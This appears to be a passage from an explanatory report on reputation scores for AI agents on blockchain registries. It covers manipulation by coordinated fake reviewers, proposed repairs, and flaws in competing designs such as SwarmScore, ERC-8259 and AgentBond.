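Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the records flagged as coordinated raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The increase on Ethereum was largest among agents with a valid file and a declared service, where it could do the most damage. The median increase for those agents was almost 16 points. Much of the activity on the other two chains looks more like software rating everything in the registry than like owners promoting their own agents.

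Other evidence against the scores doesn't depend on the flags. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If the two sets of ratings had measured the same reliability, agents with better scores on one chain should have tended to score better on the other. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes combining an agent's scores from several chains and keeping penalties in force even if the owner later unlinks the chain where they arose. Xiong and colleagues argue that each chain's scores should become reliable first, because combining them now would spread manipulation from the weakest chain to the others.

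### Leaving the defence to readers

The ERC-8004 standard warns that unfiltered scores can be manipulated through false identities, and the deployed contract calculates a mean only after the reader names the reviewers to include. The standard's designers expected other services to rate the reviewers and do the more complicated scoring.

Filtering ratings by reviewer works if the reader already knows whom to trust. The importer's agent could count only ratings from ten firms it has dealt with, and ten thousand fake reviewers would then make no difference. But a newcomer to the market has no list of trusted reviewers. Even for an agent with such a list, coverage would be small, because the average reviewer on Base had rated 9.3 agents, so ten such reviewers would cover at most 93 of the 50,985 there.

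Some companies now offer their own scores. QuickNode, which runs an explorer for the registries, combines sub-scores for feedback, validation, resistance to false identities and reliability. It excludes revoked ratings from the feedback sub-score, but many revocations lower an agent's reliability sub-score. Another service, Helixa, ignores the registry's mean and calculates its own score for agents on Base. These services can choose better formulas, but they still depend on the registry's feedback. If almost none of that feedback comes from verifiable jobs, discarding the bad records leaves little to base a score on.

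### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. Registries should have a standard test for whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range. The default score should use a median or trimmed mean and limit each reviewer's contribution. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Feedback should refer to a verified payment or task, or at least be labeled to show whether it does. Influence should cost more as the stakes rise, for instance by requiring a deposit that dishonest reviewers would lose. The registry should also group reviewers by funder or proven identity, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to wallets that share the owner's source of funds.

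Of these changes, verified payments and limits per funder should come first, because a median helps only if most ratings are honest, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the feedback on two of the chains. The researchers have not built or tested any of the changes.

Payments are hard to verify because the blockchain often doesn't show which agent a customer paid. Several agents may share a wallet, and an escrow service may collect money for all its sellers at one address. A developer in a forum discussion of Ethereum's standard also points out that when a regulated custodian signs a firm's payments, the payment history attaches to the custodian's key, so the firm's agent loses that history if the firm changes custodians. A strict payment rule could therefore exclude some of the most legitimate customers.

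### Other proposals from 2026

Several other designs try to base scores on better evidence, but most of them exist mainly on paper or on test networks.

| Design | What it specifies | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Public identities and feedback, with scoring left to readers | Over 150,000 feedback records by May 2026 |
| SwarmScore | A score from 0 to 1,000 based on completed tasks and payments | No usage figures in the draft |
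| *ERC-8259* | A score from 0 to 1,000 plus threat reports | More than 380 threat reports on a test network |
| AgentBond | Deposits, disputes and a score based on paid jobs | A working demonstration on a test network |
| AgentReputation | Separate reputations for different kinds of work | A design for a marketplace |
| Agent Health Monitor | Scores for agents' wallets, with a confidence label | About 20,000 wallets scored, according to its operator |

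Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, gives the most complete formula. It appeared in March as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. The score covers the last 90 days and adds two parts, one for browser tasks and one for sales paid through escrow:

task part = 400 × (successful tasks / tasks) × min(1, tasks / 100)

sales part = 600 × (successful sales / sales) × min(1, sales / 50)

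An agent that succeeds in 76 of 80 tasks and 38 of 40 sales gets 304 + 456 = 760. The volume factors keep a short lucky streak from producing a high score, as intended, but they also mean that failures don't lower the scores of agents with little business. Below 50 sales, the number of sales cancels out of the formula and each success earns 12 points, so an agent with 40 successes in 40 sales gets 480 for that part, the same as one with 40 in 50. At full volume, an agent can fail 15% of the time and still reach 850, the minimum for the "elite" tier.

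The score also determines how much of a buyer's payment the marketplace holds until delivery:

share held = 1 − score / 1,250, but never less than 0.25

On a job worth $1,000, an agent with a score of 850 gets $680 immediately. This rewards a good record with faster payment, but it also lets the most trusted agents steal more. The formula ignores the value of past sales, so an owner could build a good record by trading tiny amounts with its own accounts. Stone lists this kind of attack but cites a section of the draft that doesn't discuss it.

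Any marketplace that can verify a SwarmScore certificate can also forge one, because the issuer signs certificates with a secret key and a marketplace needs the same key to check the signature. A public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the issuer can create, would solve this.

AgentBond's developers argue that nobody can fake a score built from payments and lost deposits, because every event is a blockchain transaction. But an owner can hire their own agent through a second wallet, which is the usual weakness of proof of payment.

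*ERC-8259* would let other programs act on a score automatically. They would allow an agent with a score above 700 and a threat level of 0 or 1, restrict one with a score between 300 and 700, and reject one with a score below 300 or a threat level of 3 or more. The draft gives no outcome for an agent with a score of 800 and a threat level of 2.

In the discussion of *ERC-8259*, the operator of Agent Health Monitor objected that these rules ignore confidence. Agent Health Monitor labels the confidence of each score as high, medium, low or insufficient. The draft's author agreed that a future version should report confidence alongside the score.
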